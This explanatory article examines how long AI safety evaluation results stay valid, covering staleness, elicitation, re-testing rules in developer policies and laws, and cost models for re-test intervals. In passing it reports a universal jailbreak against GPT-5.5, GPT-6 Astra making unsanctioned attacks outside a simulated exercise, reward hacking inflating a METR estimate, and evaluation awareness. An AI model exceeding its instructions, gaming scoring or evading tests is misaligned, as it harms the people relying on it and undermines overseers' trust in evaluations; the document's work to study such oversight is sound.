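# How long AI safety evaluation results stay valid

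## What a safety evaluation result claims and how it goes out of date

A safety evaluation is a test of an AI system for dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies or weak protections. AI developers, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and independent groups such as METR run these tests before a model is released. A test covers one system under one set of conditions, usually over days or weeks. The decisions based on it, about whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards, last much longer. In the meantime, the developer updates the model, product teams connect it to new tools, and attackers become more skilled. A result that was right on the day of the test can therefore be wrong six months later, and evaluators disagree about how to deal with that.

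### Three kinds of evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes one design in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The gap between their success rates measures how much the model adds. In computer security, the newest example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. It is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way into a well-defended network where nobody has deliberately left one, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got in on all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2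 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise and checked whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

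A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and other protections stop harmful use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI's red team attacked the protections on GPT-5.5. The team found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

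These kinds of result are sensitive to different changes. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off, so that result concerns their underlying ability. Adding a new filter does not affect it, but could immediately overturn the jailbreak finding.

### What a result is conditional on

Stated in full, the Zero Energy result is that a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, took control of a small on-premises network in 12 of 12 attempts between 10 and 13 November 2026. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and the runs typically used about 73 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists more conditions. The software patches dated from before September 2026, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials because it worked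 badly inside nested virtual machines.

Every safety evaluation result applies to a particular configuration, depends on elicitation, assumes certain deployment conditions, and has a date, whether or not anyone writes these down. The configuration is the model version together with its system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers used to bring out what the model can do. The deployment conditions are who uses the system, for what, with what access, and which attackers it faces.

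Headlines omit elicitation more often than any other condition, but it can change a result substantially. OpenAI's playbook cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. On another set of cyber tasks, AISI found that about 8% were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and retries. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in context. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation behind it describes only a testing configuration. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting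 capability as a curve over computing budgets instead of a single score. It also warns that when extra budget brings no improvement, the model may have reached its limit, or the test protocol may have given it no way to use the extra budget.

Evaluators sometimes set a low budget deliberately. AISI caps some tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable across models. It also uses a simple harness in these tests, and it knows that this setup understates what models can do. The results are good evidence of which model is stronger, but they don't reliably show that a model cannot do something.

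That difference affects how long results stay valid. Once a particular model version has broken into a particular network, no later discovery about prompting can undo the finding. But a finding that a model could not do something depends on how hard the testers tried, and someone who tries harder later may overturn it. Decisions to release a model rely mostly on this second kind of finding.

Two sound evaluations can produce different results because deployment conditions differ. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that its own alignment evaluations found the model less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but AISI found GPT-6 Astra worse. Both findings can be right, since AISI measured one family of behaviours in simulated cyber exercises with the blocking classifiers off, while OpenAI was summarising results across its own suite. Six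 days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note acknowledging that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Many published results omit some of the conditions they were obtained under, so readers can't tell later whether those conditions have changed. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 reported results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the distinct model-and-benchmark scores lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. The results cover benchmarks of every kind, so the figure for safety tests alone could be higher or lower.

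### Routes to staleness

A stale result was sound when the testers obtained it but no longer describes the system in use. Because a result depends on many conditions, it can go stale in several ways.

A result most obviously goes out of date when the developer updates or replaces the model, sometimes without changing its name. The essay *Version Drift* notes that Google's "latest" labels for its Gemini models move to each new release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also changed under one name. The Decoder reported that in AISI's first tests it completed a simulated attack called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. About a month after launch, AISI tested a newer version, still called Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The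 rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally able versions, each succeeding a little under half the time, would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that range before.

The developer can also change what surrounds the model without changing the model itself. A new system prompt, a looser filter, a rebuilt document index or an added search tool produces a configuration that nobody tested. AISI lists significant updates and newly linked tools among the reasons to retest a deployed system.

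A safety evaluation result can go out of date when a system's users or permissions change, even if the software does not. The Frontier Model Forum considers limited releases to trusted partners typically low-risk when the concern is misuse by poorly resourced attackers. A test that justified such a release does not cover releasing the same system to everyone. Similarly, a test of an assistant that drafts emails does not cover one that is also allowed to send them.

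Better elicitation and new attacks are harder to anticipate because they require no action by the developer. The Frontier Model Forum observes that outsiders' techniques often improve quickly after a release, so people may be able to elicit abilities months later that they could not at launch. It suggests that developers either leave a buffer for this or treat results as having a "limited validity time frame". *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford Martin AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that evaluations of today's frozen models remain valid until the next update, whereas future models that keep learning from their users would move steadily away from the version that evaluators tested. The distinction is useful, but a frozen model's results can still go out of date as outsiders find better attacks and elicitation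 techniques.

Finally, a test can leak into training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public more recently. A later run of a leaked test no longer measures the same thing, so it can't renew the older score, though the leak doesn't make that score wrong. If the test is for dangerous capabilities, the error is on the side of caution, because the model looks more capable than it is. A leaked safeguard or alignment test instead makes the model look safer than it is, since it could learn the right answers without becoming any safer.

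### Stale results and invalid ones

An invalid result did not support its conclusion even on the day of the test. OpenAI's playbook gives an example from METR, which measures a model's "time horizon". This is the time a human needs for tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the apparent successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. With those successes excluded, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, although the model had not changed.

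A result can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs still show that the models could take over the network as it was configured, but they are weaker evidence that the models could have done so from the starting point AISI intended.

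Weak elicitation can mean that a result was invalid from the start or that it went out of date, depending on when a better method became available. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, so if testers could have used a better method and did not, their finding that the model cannot do something was never valid. If someone invented the method only after the test, the finding was sound at the time and later went out of date. The two cases look alike from outside, because in both a model turns out to do something that a report had ruled out.

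Rerunning a sound test can update a stale result, but no rerun can fix a result that was invalid because the test was flawed. Evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that it is being tested) may be a flaw that persists however many times the test is run. Researchers who count invalid results as short-lived ones will also overestimate how fast results decay.

### The validity period

The passing of time does not make a result stale. As *Version Drift* argues, a result loses its use when the system in service and the system under test are no longer demonstrably equivalent, and the calendar only stands in for the events that cause this. On the day of the test, though, nobody knows when those events will come. It makes sense to treat the validity period, the time from a test until its result goes stale, as a random quantity T. The survival function gives the probability that a result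 is still good at time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

For a sound result S(0) is 1, and the curve can only fall from there. How steeply it falls depends on the hazard, the rate at which results that are still valid go stale. The simplest assumption is a hazard that stays constant at some value λ, in which case

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.5 a year. After six months S is e^(−0.25), so about 78% of results still hold. After a year it is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, and after roughly 17 months half of the results are out of date. A regulator who wanted at least a 90% chance that a result still held would have to ask for a new test after about two and a half months. This sort of calculation is behind a recommendation in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe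 enough for a stated use) should include a justification for how long it stays valid and a statement of what observed behaviour would end its validity.

A single constant hazard cannot be right for every system. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes the evidence behind each deployment decision as decaying at its own rate until it falls below a threshold and the system needs certifying again. Even for one system, the rate will vary over time, staying low while the developer leaves the system unchanged and rising in the week of an update. Both the Oxford essay and *Version Drift* refer to an evaluation's "half-life", but the term strictly fits only a constant hazard.

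Shared causes of failure are a bigger problem for the model. Suppose one system has ten safeguard results, each showing that its filters block a different kind of harmful request, and each with the hazard above. If the results fail independently, about six are still valid after a year, and the chance that all ten are invalid is about one in 11,000. Now suppose that only a universal jailbreak ever defeats the filters, and that it defeats all of them. Each result still has a 61% chance of surviving the year, but the chance of losing all ten together is now 39%. Past experience would give little warning of this, because an analyst who estimated the hazard during a year without a universal jailbreak would have seen no failures and put the rate near zero.

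A change in the pace of AI progress could work in the same way. Statisticians distinguish drift, a gradual change in a system, its inputs or its behaviour, from a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Users slowly finding new purposes for a tool is drift, while a new slope in a trend is a structural break. Many writers on evaluation use "drift" for any change, including sudden updates. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI was unsure whether this was "an isolated break" or the start of a faster trend. This later jump is a better candidate for a structural break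 than the February revision, which partly corrected the old estimate because it covered progress back to late 2024.

The difference in doubling time matters to anyone who applies a result to later models in a series. Suppose a developer measures a safety margin of two doublings, where the margin is the distance between the measured capability and the level at which the safety conclusion would fail. That margin lasts 16 months if capability doubles every 8 months, but only a little over 9 months if it doubles every 4.7. Every developer relying on the same trend would then run out of margin early, at about the same time.

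### Four positions

Views on what to do about this fall into four groups.

- **Re-test on a rule.** Developers should fix in advance the changes or dates that require a new test, known as re-testing triggers, as some company policies already do.
- **Forecast the expiry.** Evaluators should estimate from trends and safety margins how long a result will hold, and publish it with an end date.
- **Monitor continuously.** Operators should watch data from the live system and let a statistical alarm show when it has moved away from what the testers saw.
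- **Doubt re-testing.** A fresh date on a test that never measured the right thing adds confidence without adding evidence.

People in all four groups could accept everything above about conditions and staleness, but they disagree on three questions of fact. The first is how fast results decay. If most last for years, a yearly re-test is more than enough, but if many fail within weeks, only monitoring could keep up. The second is whether a change in the pace of progress shows up in the data before the result expires. If it doesn't, a forecast based on the old trend is of little use. The third is whether triggers fire when they should, which depends on someone noticing the change, recognising that it is on the list, and running the test before the system does harm.

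## The case for re-testing after listed changes or on fixed dates

For most AI models in service today, the developer finishes training the weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and then serves the same weights to every user until the next release. If the system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards also stay the same, running last month's test again narrows the error bars but can't reveal a change, because the system is the same. The main argument for re-testing after listed changes is that evidence about a fixed configuration holds until somebody alters it.

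Triggers also let the developer test a change before it reaches users. An engineer who gives an assistant permission to send email knows about the change before any user does, and the company has a record of it, so the developer can hold the change back until the relevant test has run. A quarterly test would come about six weeks after the change on average. A list of triggers can also match tests to changes, so that new weights lead to a full set of tests and a filter update leads only to new safeguard tests.

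OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, ties testing to listed changes. OpenAI commits to testing every frontier model it plans to release, and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even if only its own staff will use that system. It also commits to testing an existing model when it significantly changes how the model is deployed, for example by enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the change makes the earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". Incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) need testing only if their capability rises unexpectedly.

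Full testing is expensive when releases are frequent, so OpenAI uses two levels of test. Automated "scalable evaluations" run on every covered model. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a dangerous threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, check the automated results. Because the automated tests cost little to run, OpenAI can use many triggers for re-testing.

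### What a date adds

The argument from fixed objects covers only the parts of a result that the developer controls. It leaves out elicitation, which outsiders keep improving after release. OpenAI accepts this and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It responds by watching for new techniques and reassessing "as needed", which works only if someone notices a new technique and sees that it matters.

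Re-testing on fixed dates does not depend on anyone noticing a change. If the developer re-tests every six months, no result can stay stale for longer than that without being checked, even if nobody anticipated what made it stale. This is a strong argument for fixed dates when the possible causes cannot all be listed in advance. The scheduled re-test happens whether the cause is a new prompting trick, a leaked tool, a change in who the users are or a loophole in the trigger list.

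Outsiders can also check whether a company published a report within six months of the last one, whereas only people inside the company can see whether an update made a model "significantly" more capable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a three-month interval between evaluations in its first policy, from 2023. Because the rule gave a specific interval, the company could state in its log of policy updates that one round finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

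The same episode shows a drawback of fixed dates. A deadline ensures that a test takes place but not that it is done well, and a tight deadline can make it worse. Anthropic explained that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. Some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

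### The rules developers have set themselves

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' published frameworks. It found that nine address how often to evaluate and twelve address accountability. The three largest developers have quite different arrangements, and Anthropic has changed its own more than once.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) combined a trigger with a date. A model counted as "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment, and so needed its own, if it met either of two conditions. The first was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which measures a model's improvement by how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. The second was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation improvements. Anthropic had no metric for these improvements, so it counted calendar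 months instead. This fits the argument for fixed dates, which is that they can stand in for changes nobody can measure. The company aimed to finish testing within about a month of either condition being met, and to re-approve its stronger safeguards at least once a year.

Anthropic dropped that rule when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and practices as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports.

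Anthropic does an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those already analysed, in which case it has 30 days from the finding to publish. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

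If Anthropic uses both allowances in full, the description in a Risk Report will be about seven months old when the next one replaces it, and the tests behind it could be older. Anthropic must list each model's evaluations and their results in the report, but the timing rule doesn't require it to rerun them on a model that hasn't changed. After six months, the 2025 policy called for new testing, while the current policy calls for a new report. The report may well be more useful, since it has to weigh capabilities, threats and safeguards together, but it gives less assurance that any particular result is recent.

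Google DeepMind re-tests its models after certain changes and reviews its policy on a fixed date. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and the company believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide whether a full assessment is needed, staff check each version after a round of post-training (the tuning that follows a model's main training). They compare its size, origins and benchmark scores with those of the last fully assessed version, and may also run light versions of the danger tests.

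The choice of baseline determines whether a series of small updates triggers a re-test. Suppose a developer ships 20 updates in a year, each 3% better than the one before, and treats any improvement under 5% as immaterial. If the developer compares each update with the previous one, it never has to re-test, even though performance rises by about 81% over the year. If it instead compares each update with the last fully tested version, the second update exceeds the limit.

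Google DeepMind sets no fixed interval for repeating the full assessment, but it promises "periodic" assessments of misalignment risk once a model becomes capable enough at stealth. It reviews the framework at least once a year.

### What the law adds

A second OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company follows California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI will update its Model Report, the record of its risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The framework's examples are further post-training, a riskier use or integration, and a serious incident.

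Every six months OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria. A fixed date is useful because it forces a fresh look even when nobody has noticed a change. The first exception removes much of this benefit by letting OpenAI skip the update when nobody has noticed a change in the model. OpenAI could then skip it even after better attacks or new kinds of user have appeared, since these may not count as a change in the model's capabilities. The second exception is sensible if the new model replaces the old one, but less so if customers keep using both.

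California's law also combines listed changes with fixed dates. A large developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it must review its safety framework at least once a year. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a yearly review of the developer's safety framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois's new law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

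| Rule | Change that leads to a new look | Interval | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Six months (three before October 2024) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, since July 2026 | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | The same two people, with outside review in some cases |
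| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | New frontier model, major agentic system, significant change in deployment conditions, unexpected capability gain | None in the rules on when to test | Safety Advisory Group in doubtful cases |
| OpenAI, for the EU Code and California | Case for accepting the risk materially undermined (EU) | Update decision every six months (EU), framework assessment every 12 | OpenAI |
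| Google DeepMind | New frontier model, or a later version with material gains that could undermine the case for it | Framework review every year | Internal governance bodies |
| California | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Framework review every year | Developer |
| New York, from 2027 | Release of a frontier model | Framework review every year | Developer |
| Illinois | None for the audit | Audit every year from 2028 | Independent auditor |

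Most of the intervals in the table apply to documents. A yearly framework review might find that a company's testing method is out of date, but it doesn't require the company to test any model again. Only Anthropic's old rule made elapsed time alone a reason for comprehensive new testing.

### How safety cases handle duration

A safety case can also state how long its evidence stays valid. Readers tend to treat a claim with no end date as permanent, which is why the external reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case (an argument that a model could not secretly pursue aims of its own) wanted such limits stated.

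Current policies include parts of this approach. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which they might stop holding. Google DeepMind may revise a safety case based on what it learns after release, and it can allow for later capability gains when it judges the remaining risk. Neither company commits to an expiry date for each case.

A claim limited by both time and configuration might read: "For three months from 1 March, this version of the model, with these filters and no internet access, will not give a novice the help needed to make a known biological weapon." This claim ends on 1 June, or earlier if the developer changes the version, loosens the filters or connects the model to the internet. With this wording, the developer's evidence must support the claim on the last day as well as the first. If a red team came close to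 breaking the filters in February, its failure is not enough evidence, because attackers will have another three months to practise.

Most safety cases rest on several supports, and the whole case fails if any one of them does. If the supports fail independently, each with a constant hazard, the hazards add up. Take a case that depends on a capability result with a hazard of 0.2 a year, a filter result with 0.5 and an assumption about users with 0.3. The total is 1.0 a year, so the case has an e^(−0.25), or about 78%, chance of surviving three months. A developer who wanted 90% would need to cut the total to about 0.42. The weakest support adds the most to the total, so in this example the developer would gain most by strengthening or re-testing the filters first.

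### Choosing the interval

The rules above use intervals of three months, six months and a year, but none of the documents derives its number. Engineers face a similar problem when they schedule inspections of equipment whose faults stay hidden, and a simple version of their reasoning applies here.

Let c be the cost of one round of testing and T the time between rounds. Testing then costs c/T a year. Let h be the yearly hazard, and let k be the expected loss per year while people rely on a stale result. If h is small compared with the testing frequency, the chance that a result goes stale in a given interval is about hT. When it does, this happens halfway through the interval on average, so people rely on it for another T/2. The expected loss per interval is therefore about hT × T/2 × k, and dividing by T gives khT/2 a year. The total is

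average yearly cost ≈ c/T + khT/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives c/T² = kh/2, so the best interval is

T* = √(2c/(kh))

Suppose a round of testing costs $1 million, the hazard is 0.5 a year and the loss rate is $16 million a year. Then T* is √(2/8), or half a year. At that interval the developer spends $2 million a year on testing and can expect to lose the same amount to stale results, since the two are always equal at the optimum.

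Because the formula takes a square root, the interval changes proportionally less than its inputs. If results go stale four times as fast, the interval only halves, and if testing costs four times as much, it only doubles. Anthropic's move from three months to six would be right under this formula if a proper round of testing cost four times as much, relative to the risk, as its first policy had implied. That is at least consistent with the company's complaint that the shorter interval left too little room for more comprehensive testing.

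The approximation becomes inaccurate when results go stale quickly, because it doesn't account for a result going stale only once between tests. With a constant hazard, the exact yearly cost is c/T + k[1 − (1 − e^(−hT))/(hT)]. The table below compares the intervals that minimise the approximate and exact costs, with c kept at $1 million and k at $16 million a year.

| Hazard per year | Average life of a result | Simple formula | Exact optimum |
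|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 8 years | 12 months | 12.5 months |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 6 months | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 3.7 months |
| 8 | 6.5 weeks | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 16 | 3 weeks | 1 month | Never re-test |

The surprising last row follows from the limit on what a new test can save. A test saves at most k for each year its result stays good, and results last 1/h years on average, so the average saving is at most k/h. At a hazard of 16 a year, that is $1 million, the same as the cost of the test. Above that hazard, a developer would do better to make testing much cheaper, make results last longer, or rely on something other than scheduled tests. With these figures, the exact optimum never falls below about two and a half months, however high the hazard. Fixed dates suit results that last for many months but work poorly for results that last for weeks.

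Change triggers can also reduce how often scheduled tests are needed. Suppose triggers catch three-quarters of the events that make results stale, and the developer re-tests before any of those changes goes live. Scheduled tests then have to cover only the remaining quarter, so the relevant hazard drops from 0.5 to 0.125 a year, and the simple formula's interval doubles from six months to a year. A developer can justify infrequent scheduled tests only if its triggers work well, so it needs to know what share of these events they catch.

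All this depends on k, the yearly chance of harm from relying on a stale result multiplied by the size of that harm, which nobody knows well. Two OpenAI policies show how widely the size of severe harm can vary. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, severe harm includes a single incident with more than $1 billion in losses. Under its Preparedness Framework, the threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, or the death or grave injury of thousands of people. A k of $16 million a year could mean a 1.6% yearly chance of a $1 billion incident or a 1-in-12,500 chance of a $200 billion one. No evaluation programme has the data to tell 1 in 12,500 from 1 in 125. At 1 in 125, k would be $1.6 billion a year, and the simple formula's interval would shrink from six months to 18 days.

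Most of the damage from a severe incident would fall on people outside the company, so k depends on whose losses it counts. If a developer expected to bear only 1% of the damage, its private loss rate in the original example would be $160,000 a year. A fresh result would then be worth at most $320,000 to the developer, less than a third of what the test costs, so on purely financial grounds it would never re-test. I think this is the best reason for having someone other than the developer set the interval.

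### Who decides that a change is significant

Nearly every trigger in the current rules contains a word like "significant", "material" or "meaningful", and the company that wants to ship the change usually decides whether the word applies. Critics have made this point about both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls flexibility the "fundamental design principle" of Anthropic's third version. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits that update with several improvements but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still largely depend on self-reporting.

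Developers reasonably answer that precise triggers become outdated. When Anthropic loosened its rules in 2024, it explained that new research can make a specified method obsolete, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. A numerical trigger can also miss important changes. For example, a rule based only on training compute would not catch a model that became more dangerous through better tools and prompting, which is why Anthropic's old policy needed its six-month clause.

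Significance is hard to define in advance, but that doesn't mean the company has to judge it before any test takes place. A rule could automatically require a short screening test whenever the weights change, the model gets a new tool, or customers become able to fine-tune it. None of these triggers needs interpretation, and the score would determine whether a full evaluation followed. Google DeepMind already screens versions after each post-training run, and OpenAI says that it may run "light-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model. A published pass mark and a commitment to act on it are still missing. People would have to choose the pass mark, but they would do so before they knew which product it would delay.

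### Triggers that come too late

The weakness of a trigger based on a visible jump in capability is that the model already exists by the time the jump is visible, and staff may already be using it. Anthropic's 30 days for an internal model begin when the company determines that the risks are significantly greater, so any delay in reaching that view adds to the 30 days.

The usual remedy is to set a warning threshold below the dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind defines "alert thresholds" meant to show when a model might reach a critical capability before the next full assessment. The gap needed between the two levels depends on the pace of progress and on how long the developer takes to respond. If capability doubles every D months, the developer tests every T months and a test takes d months to complete, the gap must be at least (T + d)/D doublings. For one-month tests run every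 six months, that is about 0.9 doublings at AISI's earlier doubling time for cyber tasks, eight months, and about 1.5 at its later one, 4.7 months. A gap of one doubling, which was enough at the earlier pace, would therefore be too small at the later one.

Google DeepMind may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress is so fast that the buffer no longer looks adequate. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer in effective compute but dropped the number in 2024 because it did not think the science could support a precise one. Both companies therefore depend on noticing in time that progress has sped up. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds includes a doubling of the rate of progress that AI-driven research could plausibly have caused.

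Developers can also gain time by acting on suspicion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company decided its Astra models might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It immediately began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, not only during training and evaluations. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the broader monitoring by three and a half weeks. The drawback of acting early is false alarms. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so extending it on weak evidence is expensive, though far less so than stopping work.

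### Systems that keep changing

Re-testing after listed changes is harder to apply to models that learn while in use, because they have no fixed version to test. Google DeepMind screens for capability changes when a post-training run is complete, but a model that updates itself from every conversation never completes one. The developer would have to test constantly if every update counted as a change, but if none did, the model could become very different from the version that testers saw.

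If a model keeps learning after release, the simplest fix is for the developer to let one copy learn while users get a frozen snapshot, and to replace that snapshot once a month after testing the new one. The test results then apply to the version people are using, though users have to wait for improvements. This doesn't work if the product depends on each customer's copy adapting to that customer immediately.

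Testers would have to sample individually adapted copies. If they put 300 copies through realistic use and found dangerous behaviour in none, a standard statistical rule would let them be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A product with a million adapted copies could still have nearly 10,000 dangerous ones, and the sample would reveal little about what happens when a user deliberately teaches a copy something harmful. Fixed dates suit this situation better than triggers, since testers can take a sample on any given day without deciding which version they are testing. But the result describes only the copies as they were that day, and they keep changing.

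The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and validate each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan. The changes can include updates that the software makes automatically. For example, a company that sells a program for spotting tumours in scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, on condition that each retrained version finds at least as many tumours in a held-back set of images as the original did.

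The main difference from the AI developers' rules is what happens by default. A change to a frontier model usually goes ahead without a full evaluation unless the developer finds it significant. The maker of a medical device with an authorised plan can make the changes the FDA has approved in advance, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application. The FDA also settles the list of changes and the pass marks before the maker has a finished update ready to ship. Using this approach for AI models would answer much of the complaint about discretion. It could also cover a model that learns in use, because the regulator would approve limits on the learning process instead of each new version.

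Medical-device change plans would be hard to copy in full for general-purpose AI models. A tumour detector has one intended use and a score that measures how well it performs, so the developer and regulator can define a harmless update in advance. One round of post-training on a general-purpose model can alter its behaviour across thousands of uses, including some that nobody has thought to test. A change plan for such a model could reasonably cover narrow modifications, such as a new filter, a longer context or access to one more tool, but new weights would still need the full set of tests.

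## The case for forecasting when a result will expire

A six-month rule gives the same interval to a model just below a dangerous level of capability and to a model far below it. Forecasters would rather calculate the interval from the test itself. If capability rises at a steady rate g, and the safety margin on the day of the test is m, the safety conclusion should last for about

T ≈ m/g

The evaluator can then put an end date on the report, and the developer can schedule the next test before that date. The buffer for Google DeepMind's alert thresholds is calculated in the opposite direction, starting with the interval between tests and working out the margin needed.

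METR has made claims of this kind without writing down a formula. After evaluating GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control. That conclusion covered models OpenAI had not yet built. METR later estimated the time horizon of one of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged that the result was on trend and that the model was a low-risk incremental improvement. If the model had been far above the trend, the earlier conclusion would have expired early.

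### What the formula covers

The formula suits claims about a developer's whole range of models, such as "nothing we offer can take over a defended network". Each new release moves the developer's best model closer to the capability level at which that claim fails, even though the old test result remains true of the old model.

Forecasting also helps set the gaps between tests while a model is still in training. A developer that tests a partly trained model needs to know how much more training it can do before the next test. The forecast has to use the rate of improvement in that training run, because a single run can take a model from useless to state-of-the-art in a few months, far faster than the field as a whole improves.

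A fixed model can also gain capability as people find better ways to use it. If new prompting methods and tools add the equivalent of 3 points a year to a model with a 10-point margin, the margin lasts about 40 months. Nobody has measured that rate well, and the gains tend to come in jumps, so this is the least reliable of the three uses.

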